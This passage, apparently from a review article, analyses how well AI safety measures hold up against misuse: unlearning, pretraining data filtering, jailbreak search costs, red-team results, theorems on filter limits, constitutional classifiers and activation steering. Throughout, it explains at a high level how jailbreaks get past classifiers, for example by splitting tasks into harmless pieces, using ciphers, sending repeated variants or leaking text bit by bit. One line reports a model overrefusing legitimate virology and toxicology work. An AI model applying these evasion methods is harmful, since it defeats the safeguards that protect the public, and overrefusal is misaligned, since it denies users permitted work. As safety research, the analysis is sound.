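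One of their examples shows why a leak can be hard to interpret. They asked for the new number of a Polish bus route that used to be 666. Under greedy decoding, the unlearned models gave irrelevant text, but among 64 samples they gave the right answer, 669, as did a model retrained without the removed material. A number close to 666 is an easy guess, so one correct reply among 64 doesn't show that a model still stores the fact. Even perfect unlearning would leave a nonzero probability of guessing the answer.

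Reisizadeh and colleagues also propose a better method, which repeatedly samples answers to the questions during training and adds the most revealing ones to the material the model must unlearn. On one of the tests, leakage stayed close to zero even with 128 replies per question. For any single question, though, 128 replies without a leak are compatible with a leak rate of up to about 2%. The method also trains on a fixed list of questions, so good results on that list are weak evidence about prompts designed to get around the training.

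### Leaving the knowledge out of training

Filtering the pretraining data prevents a model from learning the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Their strongest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, or 8 to 9% of the documents. They tested the models on questions about harmless biology as a proxy for dangerous knowledge.

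The filtered models scored about as well as guessing when they had to judge each answer without seeing the other options. Filtering did not reduce their general abilities. A further 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of relevant text restored much less of the knowledge than it did in models with other safeguards. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. With whole documents filtered, the equivalent fraction was about one-thirtieth. Restoring the token-filtered model's medical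 knowledge took 13 times as much medical text as restoring it after a leading unlearning method.

None of these models gives medical or biological text a probability of zero. Rathi and Radford's model still wrote medical words when a question contained them, but it almost always used them wrongly. One answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Filtering lowers the probability that such text is correct. Suppose a set of instructions involves 20 choices, each with one correct option out of four, and a model without knowledge of the subject gives all four the same probability. It would get all 20 right about once in a trillion attempts.

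A prompt could still make the model that lacks this knowledge write the correct instructions, for example by listing them. But an adversary who doesn't know the right choices cannot tell that prompt from the trillion or so that lead to wrong instructions. Lacking the knowledge is much stronger protection than refusal, because a refusing model still contains the knowledge and a jailbreak only has to elicit it.

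The protection depends on how much of the targeted material the filter removes. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2's training documents were in English, with only occasional scraps of French, yet prompts could still get it to produce basic French. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) identifies the main difficulty as labelling huge datasets accurately, and explores training methods that confine dangerous knowledge to particular weights, which developers can then delete. In practice, filters may target something other than dangerous knowledge. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing personal data and sexually explicit material before pretraining, and leaves filters for specific harms to future work.

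### What a prompt can put back

A prompt can also supply the missing knowledge. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer to each question, the models did well. Circuit breaking, a safeguard added after pretraining that scrambles the network's internal processing of dangerous subjects, prevented this. But no combination of safeguards they tested withstood both further training and a passage with the answer.

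An adversary who has to supply the passage gains little, but the risk is greater when the model can look things up itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of safety research, lists online search among the ways a model could regain abilities that training left out. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person could use the same search tool without the model. That is true of facts anyone can look up, but less true when the useful part is combining many documents.

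*UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) argues that a prompt can sometimes restore more knowledge than it contains. In its example, a developer removes all knowledge of tigers from a model but keeps what it knows about cats, stripes and large animals, which it needs for other subjects. A user can then define a tiger as a big striped cat, and the model can reason about tigers again. The same could happen with a weapon if the model still knows enough chemistry. The paper supports this with reasoning, not an experiment. How much a model can work out from a short definition will depend on its ability and on how much related knowledge remains. The small models in the filtering experiments are therefore a poor guide to what a much more capable model could infer.

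Filtering is also less suited to preventing behaviour that requires no special knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues point to two other projects that filtered out toxic text and produced models that were sometimes easier to jailbreak than unfiltered ones. They suggest that precise facts come from a small share of documents, which a filter can remove, whereas a tendency to insult people or go along with harmful requests can emerge without any particular document. If a model has learned ordinary words and its training text includes people arguing, a few examples in the prompt can be enough to get it to write an insult.

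## How hard is it to find the prompt?

Expert testers have found jailbreaks for some kinds of harmful content in ten minutes, while one team searched a newer system for about 74 hours without finding a general jailbreak. The existence theorem doesn't predict either result, because it gives the length of a suitable prompt, not how hard it is to find.

### Repeating the request

An adversary can avoid searching for a prompt by sending the same request repeatedly until the model gives a harmful reply. If each try independently has probability p of producing one, the chance of at least one in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At p = 10⁻⁴, that chance is about 63% after 10,000 tries and about 99% after 46,000.

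| Probability per try | Tries for a 50% chance | Tries for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 7 |
| 1 in 100 | 69 | 459 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6,900 | 46,000 |
| 1 in a million | 690,000 | 4.6 million |

Making this many attempts would cost relatively little. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. If each request and each refusal took 100 tokens, 46,000 tries would cost about $220 and 4.6 million would cost about $22,000. Two practical problems are bigger obstacles than the price. A company can notice an account that sends the same dangerous request thousands of times and close it. The adversary also has to pick out the one harmful reply from tens of thousands of others, which is hard for someone who doesn't know what a correct answer looks like.

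A prompt that makes a harmful answer more likely reduces the number of tries needed. Suppose a dangerous project needs answers to 20 separate questions, and the model answers each with a probability of one in 10,000 per try. Getting all 20 answers by repetition alone takes 200,000 tries on average. With a prompt that raises the probability to one half, it takes 40, plus the work of finding the prompt once.

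Safety training also affects the two approaches very differently. If training makes harmful replies a thousand times rarer, an adversary who simply repeats a prompt needs a thousand times as many attempts. In Wolf and colleagues' mixture, making the ill-behaved component a thousand times rarer adds only a sentence or two to the prompt. If the theorem applies to a model, lengthening the prompt is therefore far easier than repetition, provided that the adversary can find the right sentences.

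### What an existence proof leaves out

The theorem's averaging argument shows that a suitable prompt exists but doesn't identify it. Trying every prompt would take far too long. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ ten-token prompts, and a computer testing a billion per second would need more than 10³⁰ years.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) gives an extreme example of how hard it can be to find an input that exists. The example is a hypothetical model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. SHA-256 is a standard function that scrambles any text into a string of 256 bits. The probability that a random input produces a particular hash is easy to estimate, at about one in 2²⁵⁶. Some long input almost certainly produces that hash, but finding one is computationally infeasible.

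Language models are much easier to search than hash functions. Changing a word in a prompt often shifts the probability of the harmful text a little, so an adversary can keep the changes that raise it. Someone with the network's weights can also calculate which changes look promising. How well this works varies from model to model, and the theorem doesn't cover it.

The theorem's construction avoids the search by sampling the prompt from the ill-behaved component, or from a good stand-in for it. Anyone who has a model's weights can try to train a stand-in, as Wolf and colleagues did. Developers often already have a "helpful-only" version of the model, without its safeguards, that could serve as one. Someone with only chat access could train a different model to misbehave and use its text as a prompt, but they would have to send the text to find out whether it works, because they could not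 calculate how strongly it favours the target's ill-behaved component, if it has one.

### Estimating very small probabilities

Developers would like to know how rare working prompts are without having to find one. Wu and Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, studied a simple version of this problem. They asked what share of random prompts makes a model write a particular token under greedy decoding, when the share is too small to measure by sampling. If that share is one in a billion, an adversary who tries prompts at random needs a billion tries on average.

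They used three small transformers, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random prompt, such as strings of English words or fragments of code. For each combination of model and prompt type, they ran about 4.3 billion prompts to measure the share that produced each token, then selected 256 tokens with shares between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times, usually too few for a given token to appear even once by chance.

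Importance sampling methods search for prompts that favour the token, then correct the estimate for the bias this introduces. Extrapolation methods fit a probability distribution to the network's internal activity or scores and extend it to values that never occurred in the sample. Both beat random sampling, and importance sampling was the more accurate of the two. However, importance sampling has to find working prompts, which is the same difficulty an attacker faces. Wu and Hilton still consider extrapolation promising because it does not have to find them.

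*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that searching for inputs that produce the rarest tokens often finds none, and the estimated probability is then exactly zero. A developer who took that zero literally would conclude that no such prompt exists.

Parulekar and Liu's alternative breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones, just as a one-in-a-billion chance is the product of nine one-in-ten chances. It works on the network's internal activity instead of its input. When they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, it beat the strongest earlier method on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer one. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, an older extrapolation method could do better because it tends to overestimate. A developer might reasonably prefer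 that bias for a catastrophic harm. But nobody has shown that any of these methods works for a harmful reply of hundreds of tokens from a large model.

### Forecasting from a small test

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) worked with full-sized chatbots and asked whether any of the next 100,000 prompts would work if none of 1,000 test prompts did.

Jones and colleagues measured each prompt's probability of producing the harmful output. This is informative even when the probability is tiny, while a single reply shows only whether the prompt worked that time. They found that the highest probabilities grow predictably with the number of prompts. If one prompt in n has a probability of at least Q(n), then −log Q(n) falls approximately as a power of n.

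For example, suppose that one prompt in 100 gives the harmful text a probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 gives it at least 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts, one prompt in 10,000 reaches about 0.2%, and one in 100,000 reaches about 1.7%. A test that drew one reply from each of 1,000 prompts would very probably have produced no harmful text.

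To check such forecasts, the researchers had a helpful-only version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They then used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a simpler statistical method. If the 72% and the 1.7 cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method is often useful but sometimes badly wrong, though it underestimated the danger only 34% of the time.

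Most of these tests tracked the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little computation. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a telltale word. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the best prompt would work more than half the time.

They also found that many weak prompts can add up to a high risk. If someone sends 100,000 different requests, each with a one-in-100,000 chance of a harmful reply, the chance of getting at least one harmful reply is again about 63%, even though no request is a jailbreak in the usual sense.

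The forecasts assume that future prompts come from the same source as the tested ones. An adversary who learns from each refusal breaks that assumption, and Jones and colleagues leave this case to later work.

### Repeated attempts as escape from a trap

An adversary can submit many random variants of a refused request, a strategy between repeating it exactly and searching for a prompt that works. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, describes this with a physics model of a particle jostled by heat until it escapes from a trap. Each request has a fixed barrier, and each variant adds a random one. If the effective barrier for a request is E, an attempt succeeds with probability e^(−E), so adding 2.3 to E multiplies the expected number of attempts by ten.

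Attacks succeed early on requests with low barriers, so the share of requests that still fail depends increasingly on the hardest ones. Earlier studies described the decline in this share as a power law with a fixed exponent. Biroli's model predicts that the exponent grows with the number of attempts, and in the experiments it rose from 0.1 after two attempts to above 2 after several hundred.

Biroli fitted the model to results from up to 100 variants of each of 400 harmful requests, then used it to predict results for up to 10,000 variants. For two Qwen language models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, the predicted share of requests for which no variant had worked was off by a factor of about 1.2. A competing formula was off by factors of about 1.7 and 1.9.

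The success rates are much less certain than the shape of the curve. One automatic judge labelled 4.4% of the replies unsafe, while a stricter one labelled 0.3%. In a blind check, people agreed with only 14% of the first judge's unsafe labels and 79% of the second's. An adversary who relied on the first judge would have to read about seven flagged replies to find each harmful one. The predictions still held under both judges. Under the stricter labels, up to 43 of the 400 requests never produced a harmful reply.

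Biroli tested only open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Most of the experiments added noise directly to the network's input vectors, which someone typing into a chatbot cannot do, though a check with altered characters gave a similar pattern. Biroli's model, like Jones and colleagues' forecasts, doesn't cover attacks that adapt to earlier replies.

Adapting an attack to the model's responses makes a large difference on current systems. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, a June 2026 study, tested Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 with four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful goals. Both models resisted most attempts. Adaptive attacks accounted for most of the successes, while fixed ways of disguising a request almost never worked. Forecasts based on blind attempts are therefore likely to overstate the effort a determined adversary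 needs.

### What expert testers find

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has a red team, a group that attacks systems to test them. The team looks for universal jailbreaks, which get a model to keep giving accurate harmful information over the many exchanges a real project would need, not just to make one toxic remark.

Davies, who leads the team, reported in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) that it had broken every frontier model it tested. The team needed about five hours to get help with biological misuse and ten minutes to get other harmful content. For some models, the time had risen from ten minutes to seven hours within six months, which fits the 40-fold difference in the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Models' capability explained only about 10% of the variation in their resistance, and Davies credits the gains to developers' work on safeguards.

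*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, 2026) reports that in 2026 the red team took about six hours to get past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT and obtain hacking tips. This is close to the longest times from 2025, but the kind of harm was different, so the comparison is weak evidence about the trend.

A newer system resisted attacks for longer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, describes how outside contractors tested the model's safeguards against cyberattacks. One company, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests. It found no universal jailbreak and did not obtain a working attack from Fable 5.1 alone. Another, 10a Labs, sent more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing an attacker could use as a weapon. An automated attacker built by a third company, Gray Swan, obtained useful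 information for 2 of 200 harmful or borderline questions, both borderline.

Seventy-four hours of testing without success is weak evidence that no universal jailbreak exists. If a team with these skills needed 25 hours on average to find one, and success came at random, it would still find none in 74 hours about one time in 20. If it needed 74 hours on average, it would find none 37% of the time. The result suggests that this system is harder to break than those that testers broke in five to seven hours, but the testers, tasks and definitions of success were different. Anthropic also hired the testers and reviewed their results.

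The testers came closest by dividing a task into parts that each looked harmless. In four sessions they got a working attack, but only after a second, less capable model supplied the critical steps. Fable 5.1 produced defensive or educational material that Anthropic's rules allow. Making harmful replies less likely would not prevent this, because none of Fable 5.1's replies was harmful by itself.

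These tests covered the whole product, including the classifiers around the model. The same card also reports tests of the model without the classifiers. When testers sent it harmful requests with no jailbreak attempt and no added instructions, 5.3% of the replies failed Anthropic's deliberately strict grading. Milder harms make up much of that figure, and an adversary hardly needs to search for a prompt that produces them.

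### How good are the answers?

A jailbreak is less useful if it makes the model worse at the task. The theorem doesn't establish whether this happens, because its score measures how badly behaved a reply is, not whether it is correct. Complicated jailbreaks can reduce accuracy by distracting the model or by disguising the question so that it is hard to decode. Earlier researchers called this loss a "jailbreak tax".

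Jailbreaks reduce accuracy much less in stronger models. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models and measured their accuracy on five sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about biology. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6, set to think for as long as possible, lost 7.7%. Under the strongest automated jailbreak, Opus 4.6 lost only 2%.

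This is partly because 19 of the 28 jailbreaks hide the request in a cipher, and weaker models often fail to decode it. The loss was also larger on questions that need more reasoning. Across all the models, it averaged 21.8% on the set that depended most on reasoning and 12.0% on the set that depended least.

Zhu and colleagues helped the adversary somewhat by trying ten ways of asking each question and counting only the best. But multiple-choice questions may understate how much a jailbreak hurts performance on longer tasks, where errors accumulate. A model that normally gets each step right 95% of the time would complete a 20-step project 36% of the time. If a jailbreak reduces its accuracy at each step by 7.7%, that falls to 7%, while a 2% reduction leaves it at 24%. In a preliminary test on an agentic task, the average loss was 40%.

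Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic advise developers not to count on jailbreaks making a frontier model much less capable. The evidence supports this advice for individual questions. There is less evidence for long projects, where even a modest loss of capability could matter.

The output of a claimed jailbreak may not be dangerous. SecurityWeek reported that when a researcher announced a jailbreak of Fable 5, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs had not come from that model and that the rest was general information already public. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, but a fair test has to check what the model's answer contains as well as whether it answered.

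### Protection or delay?

The increasing effort needed to find a prompt can be seen as real protection. Most people who might misuse a chatbot are not experts and won't spend days searching. A long search also involves many failed attempts, which give the company a chance to notice. Anthropic judges the severity of a jailbreak by four factors: how much it helps an attacker, how widely it works, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily an attacker can get hold of it, which Anthropic calls discoverability.

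On the other reading, the difficulty of finding a prompt only delays misuse, because once one person finds it, everybody can use it. If a universal jailbreak takes seven hours to find and a thousand people use it, that is about 25 seconds of searching per user. Automation may reduce the time further. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced a technique that automatically generates universal jailbreaks, even against the best-defended systems.

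Developers can block a jailbreak once they know about it. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that Fable 5 returned in July 2026, after a jailbreak had prompted US export controls, and that a new classifier blocked that technique in over 99% of cases. Whether this provides protection depends on how quickly adversaries find the next jailbreak.

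Suppose adversaries always need F hours to find a new jailbreak and the developer needs R hours to discover and block it. At least one jailbreak then works for a fraction R/(F + R) of the time. If R is 72 hours and F is 7, that fraction is 91%. If F is 700 hours, it drops to 9%. Ten teams that divided the search perfectly would cut F to 70 hours and raise the fraction to 51%. If the finder keeps a jailbreak secret, the developer may take much longer to discover it, which raises R.

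Making the prompt harder to find therefore protects best against harms that take many people or a long time to carry out, such as a flood of scams. It protects less against a harm that a single successful attempt could cause, because a prompt that works only briefly may be enough. The developer of an open model cannot block such a prompt in copies that people have already downloaded. Davies found open models about 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

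## Does the argument still hold when filters surround the model?

The argument does not automatically hold for a model with filters, because a filter can block a reply and so reduce the probability that harmful text reaches the user to exactly zero. The adversary also needs a single prompt that gets past both the model's training and the filter. Researchers have proved that filters cannot be perfect, but only for idealised filters or specially built models. In one set of tests, filters cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, though testers have since found ways past them.

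### One prompt has to defeat both

A commercial chatbot usually contains more than a language model. A classifier (a program trained to sort text into categories) may check the prompt before the model receives it, and another may check the reply. The company can also limit what each account does and have people review suspicious conversations. The theorems of Wolf and colleagues don't account for these safeguards. They cover a single model with fixed weights, which an adversary can influence only through its prompt.

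Write a(x, y) for the probability that the filters let reply y through after prompt x. The probability that the user receives harmful text is then

Σ P(y | x) · a(x, y),

summed over all harmful replies y. Softmax keeps every P(y | x) above zero, but a(x, y) can be exactly zero. If the filter recognises every harmful reply, the sum is zero after every prompt, however likely the model makes those replies. Top-p sampling also produces zeros, but they depend on the model's own probabilities, which a prompt can change. A filter can judge what the reply contains. It can also reject every reply, whereas a system that picks the best of several always shows one of them.

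Real filters miss some harmful replies. But proving that some prompt defeats the model and that some prompt defeats the filter would not prove that one prompt defeats both. In the earlier worked example, each harmful sentence adds 5 nats of evidence, and the adversary needs five such sentences to give the ill-behaved component nearly all the weight. If a filter rejects prompts with more than two of them, that component's weight is at most 0.0022% for any prompt the filter accepts.

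The theorem's assumptions do not make filtering hopeless, because a nearly ideal filter exists within the mixture. A prompt works only if its likelihood ratio P₋(s)/P₊(s) is very large, and a filter could check that ratio. If the ill-behaved component has a prior weight of one in a billion, blocking every prompt with a ratio above a million would keep that component's weight after any allowed prompt to about 0.1% or less. The filter would block fewer than one in a million texts from the well-behaved component, because the ratio averages at most 1 over such texts. However, nobody can calculate these ratios for a real model, and real users' prompts don't come from P₊.

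An adversary will look for a prompt that both makes the model produce harmful text and gets past the filter. Suppose that 1% of the prompts an adversary tries defeat the model and 1% get past the filter. If the two are independent, one prompt in 10,000 does both. The share could be as high as 1% if the same prompts work against both, or zero if every prompt that defeats the model also triggers the filter. A filter therefore adds the most protection when it fails on different prompts than the model does.

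### Can a filter judge meaning?

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *LLM Censorship* that filters which judge the meaning of a text have limits that better training cannot remove. Their first result is about text that contains computer programs, and it relies on Rice's theorem. By this theorem, no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether its behavior has a given property, unless all programs or none have that property. For example, a program might do something forbidden only after finishing some other calculation, and no general method can tell whether an arbitrary calculation ever finishes.

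This rules out perfect sorting, but a filter could still be safe by blocking every program it cannot verify. It would then block many harmless programs too. The theorem also holds only for computers with unlimited memory, so it does not technically apply to real ones, as Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge. They reply that checking what a program does is also hard in practice, and give detecting computer viruses as an example.

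Their second result covers texts of limited length. It assumes that the model can apply any reversible transformation the user describes, such as a cipher, and that a disguised harmful text still counts as harmful if the user can decode it. Any innocent-looking reply could then be a harmful one in disguise. A filter that has only the reply to check, and no information about which transformations the user can reverse, must therefore block everything or allow everything.

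The first assumption is hard to meet because a transformation that turned dangerous instructions into a sensible soup recipe would have to fit those particular texts, and the adversary doesn't know the instructions yet. Glukhov and colleagues expect a real attacker to use a general method such as encryption. But encrypted text looks like gibberish, and a filter could block it for that reason alone. They also note that this result does not apply to filters that see the prompt and reply together.

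Their third argument applies even to a filter that classifies every text correctly. A harmful program can consist of functions that are each harmless, so a user could request them in separate conversations and combine them. Even a service that allowed only two possible replies could leak a forbidden text one bit at a time. At eight bits per character, a page of 3,000 characters would take 24,000 requests, and the model would have to work from exactly the same text each time.

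Glukhov and colleagues concede that the user must already know how the pieces fit together, which may be the hard part. For example, a user who knows which letters to request, and in what order, already has the text. The argument is stronger when the pieces are large and the plan for combining them is simple. The testers who attacked Fable 5.1 came closest to succeeding when they divided a task in this way.

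Glukhov and colleagues conclude that developers should treat harmful output as a computer security problem, using measures such as access controls and user monitoring. Monitoring can connect requests that look harmless individually, but only if the company can tell that they come from the same person. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) describes campaigns to copy a model's abilities by collecting its replies, often through networks of fraudulent accounts. Early evidence suggests that new defences have cut the data these campaigns collect by 90 to 99%. People can therefore evade limits on accounts, but doing so takes effort and does not always work.

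### Filters with less computing power than the model

A filter has to run on little computation, so it usually does less than the model it guards. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that this difference can let a harmful prompt past the filter. They use time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic tool that hides a message until someone has done a set amount of computation. Such a puzzle is quick to make but slow to solve. If the model has time to solve it and the filter doesn't, a prompt can contain an instruction that only the model can read.

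Their main theorem is that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model and a second source of prompts that make this model produce harmful output, such that no filter much faster than the model can tell the two sources apart. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which is a standard but unproven assumption in cryptography. Two further theorems extend the result to slower and more powerful filters, but they require the model to cooperate with the adversary using a cryptographic key.

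Another theorem is about filters on the output. For any model, there is a second model of similar speed whose outputs are harmful by some standard, but which no efficient filter can tell apart from the first model's outputs. This holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model does.

We can conclude less about ordinary chatbots from these theorems than their titles suggest. Wolf and colleagues' result covers every model that meets its conditions, while Ball and colleagues' main theorem shows only that there is some model a fast filter cannot protect. They admit that this model behaves in a contrived way. A chatbot that cannot solve the puzzle, or that refuses the instruction inside it, is not affected. Ball and colleagues answer that contrived weaknesses have led to real attacks before. In 2016, for instance, thieves stole over $60 million by exploiting a seemingly theoretical flaw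 in programs on the Ethereum network.

In the theorem about outputs, the standard of harm is also chosen as part of the proof. Ball and colleagues point out that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. Dangerous instructions in plain language are fairly close to that case, because they are useful only to a reader who can understand them. Ball and colleagues' example of a business plan that saves money by quietly excluding certain clients is much harder to judge.

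Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside the model's internals cannot guarantee safety. This does not rule out filters that read the internals, or filters as capable as the model. They ask why anyone with a filter that capable would still need the untrusted model. One possible answer is that a network can recognise dangerous chemistry very well without being useful for anything else.

### What classifiers have achieved

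The best-documented filters are Anthropic's, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The developers start with a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. It permits content about school chemistry, for example, but forbids content about purifying restricted chemicals. A model without safeguards writes examples of each kind, and the developers train two classifiers on these examples and on translated or disguised versions of them. One classifier checks the prompt, and the other scores the reply after every token and stops it once the score passes a threshold.

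Anthropic offered outsiders up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would get an early version of the system to answer ten forbidden questions about weapons of mass destruction. According to Anthropic, 183 people took part. In more than 3,000 hours, nobody obtained all ten answers with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives. One attempt seemed to succeed only because a programming error let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the reply. This version also refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

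Sharma and colleagues then trained more practical classifiers to block information about chemical weapons and tested them on jailbreaks that were not in the training data. Anthropic reports that 86% of these jailbreaks succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with them. The classifiers raised the share of ordinary traffic refused by 0.38 percentage points and the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

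A success rate of 4.4% is an average over a fixed set of attacks, so it doesn't measure what a persistent adversary can do. If attempts were independent, 50 of them would give an 89% chance of at least one success. Anthropic later reported that participants in a bug bounty found one universal jailbreak.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) identified two weaknesses in this design. Attackers could scatter a request across harmless-looking text, or have the model disguise its reply so that it looked harmless without the prompt. The remedy is an "exchange" classifier, which reads the reply together with the prompt. The second weakness resembles the one in Glukhov and colleagues' theorem about outputs, and the remedy matches the exception they noted.

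This classifier took 50% more compute to run than the earlier pair, so the researchers added a lighter first check and sent only suspicious exchanges to the classifier. In the final version, the first check is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum at each token of numbers the guarded model has already produced internally. The probe adds almost no compute and passes about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. Because it uses the model's internals, Ball and colleagues' conclusion about external filters does not apply to it.

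The table compares the four systems. A serious failure is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer.

| System | Serious failures | Queries by testers | Computing cost (first system = 100) | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
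| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The numbers of failures are small. At the first system's failure rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 failures on average, but would produce one or none about 12% of the time. The evidence is stronger for the three newer systems together, which had 8 failures in 993,000 queries, compared with about 19 expected at the first system's rate. However, the systems guarded different models, and the forbidden questions changed between tests.

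No tester found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours. That is encouraging, but the bounty on the two-stage system without the probe had not produced one either, and outside experts using automated tools later found one for that system. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that by October 2026 the company had met its goal of building an automated attacker at least as good at finding jailbreaks as all its bounty participants combined. Developers can use such a tool to find and fix weaknesses sooner, but attackers can also automate their searches.

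Getting past a filter can also make the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks that break up the request and disguise the reply. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of difficult science questions correctly, but only 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other. Zhu and colleagues found much smaller drops in newer models, so this protection may not last.

### Gaps, false alarms and human review

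A classifier screens only the traffic that passes through it. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes an 11-month period in which Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors. An adversary with access to such a channel would have had to overcome only the model's own training.

Filters can also miss a technique until someone reports it. In June 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. This jailbreak prompted the US export controls. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company then suspended the model for everyone because it could not check users' nationality. Before the model's return, Anthropic added a classifier that targets this technique, so the classifier's success is little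 evidence that filters would catch techniques nobody has reported yet.

Stricter filters would catch more harmful content but also raise more false alarms. In August 2026, Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% because too many harmless requests were triggering them (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). The model still refused work in fields such as virology and toxicology, where the same knowledge can be used for medicine or weapons.

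Even a low rate of false alarms can overwhelm human reviewers. Suppose one exchange in a million is harmful, and a classifier catches 95% of harmful exchanges but also flags 0.05% of harmless ones. Among 100 million exchanges, it would catch 95 of the 100 harmful ones and flag about 50,000 harmless ones. About one flag in 530 would be correct, so reviewers need a way to decide which to read first.

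In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) have the model itself provide such a ranking. After each reply, Claude receives a short instruction to judge the conversation, and its answer includes a priority score for human review. At a 1% false-alarm rate, Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures exclude harmful conversations that both Fable 5 and the stronger classifier missed.

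The assessment comes after the reply, so it cannot stop that reply from reaching the user. It can still expose patterns of misuse, and Anthropic says it has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. Because the same network writes the reply and assesses the conversation, the method also avoids the gap in computing power on which Ball and colleagues' main theorem depends. But using one network makes the two tasks more likely to fail together. A prompt that makes the model produce harmful text might also make it underrate the harm in the conversation.

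### Changing the model's internal state

A developer can also alter the model's internal state while it writes, instead of checking its text. Wolf and colleagues end their paper on the limits of alignment by recommending such methods, particularly representation engineering, a form of the activation steering mentioned earlier. Researchers compare the network's internal states on examples of good and bad behaviour to extract a vector, multiply it by a chosen strength r, and add the result at one or more layers.

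Some of the same researchers analysed the method in a later paper, Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*. They assume that the vector's total effect on the last layer separates good answers from bad ones by some margin. If every answer counts as either good or bad, their first theorem is equivalent to

odds of harm with steering ≤ odds of harm without it × e^(−2mr),

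where m combines the margin with the effect that each unit of r has on the last layer. With m = 1 and r = 2.5, steering divides the odds by at least e⁵, or about 148. A prompt that would produce harm 95% of the time then does so at most 11% of the time.

They describe this as a guarantee of alignment, which prompting methods cannot give. For any one prompt, a large enough steering strength r makes harm as unlikely as the developer wants, though never impossible. But the theorem does not give one value of r that works for every prompt. At the same setting, a prompt that produces harm 99.99% of the time without steering could still do so 98.5% of the time. The vector must also keep separating good answers from bad ones after the adversary's prompt, and an adversary might look for a prompt that makes it fail.

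Steering also makes the model less helpful. The added vector has little to do with a question about, say, international law, so it acts like random noise on the scores of the right and wrong answers. If P₀ is the probability of a correct answer without steering, the second theorem gives, for most questions, an upper limit of the form

P₀ / (P₀ + (1 − P₀) · c · (1 + v²r²/2)),

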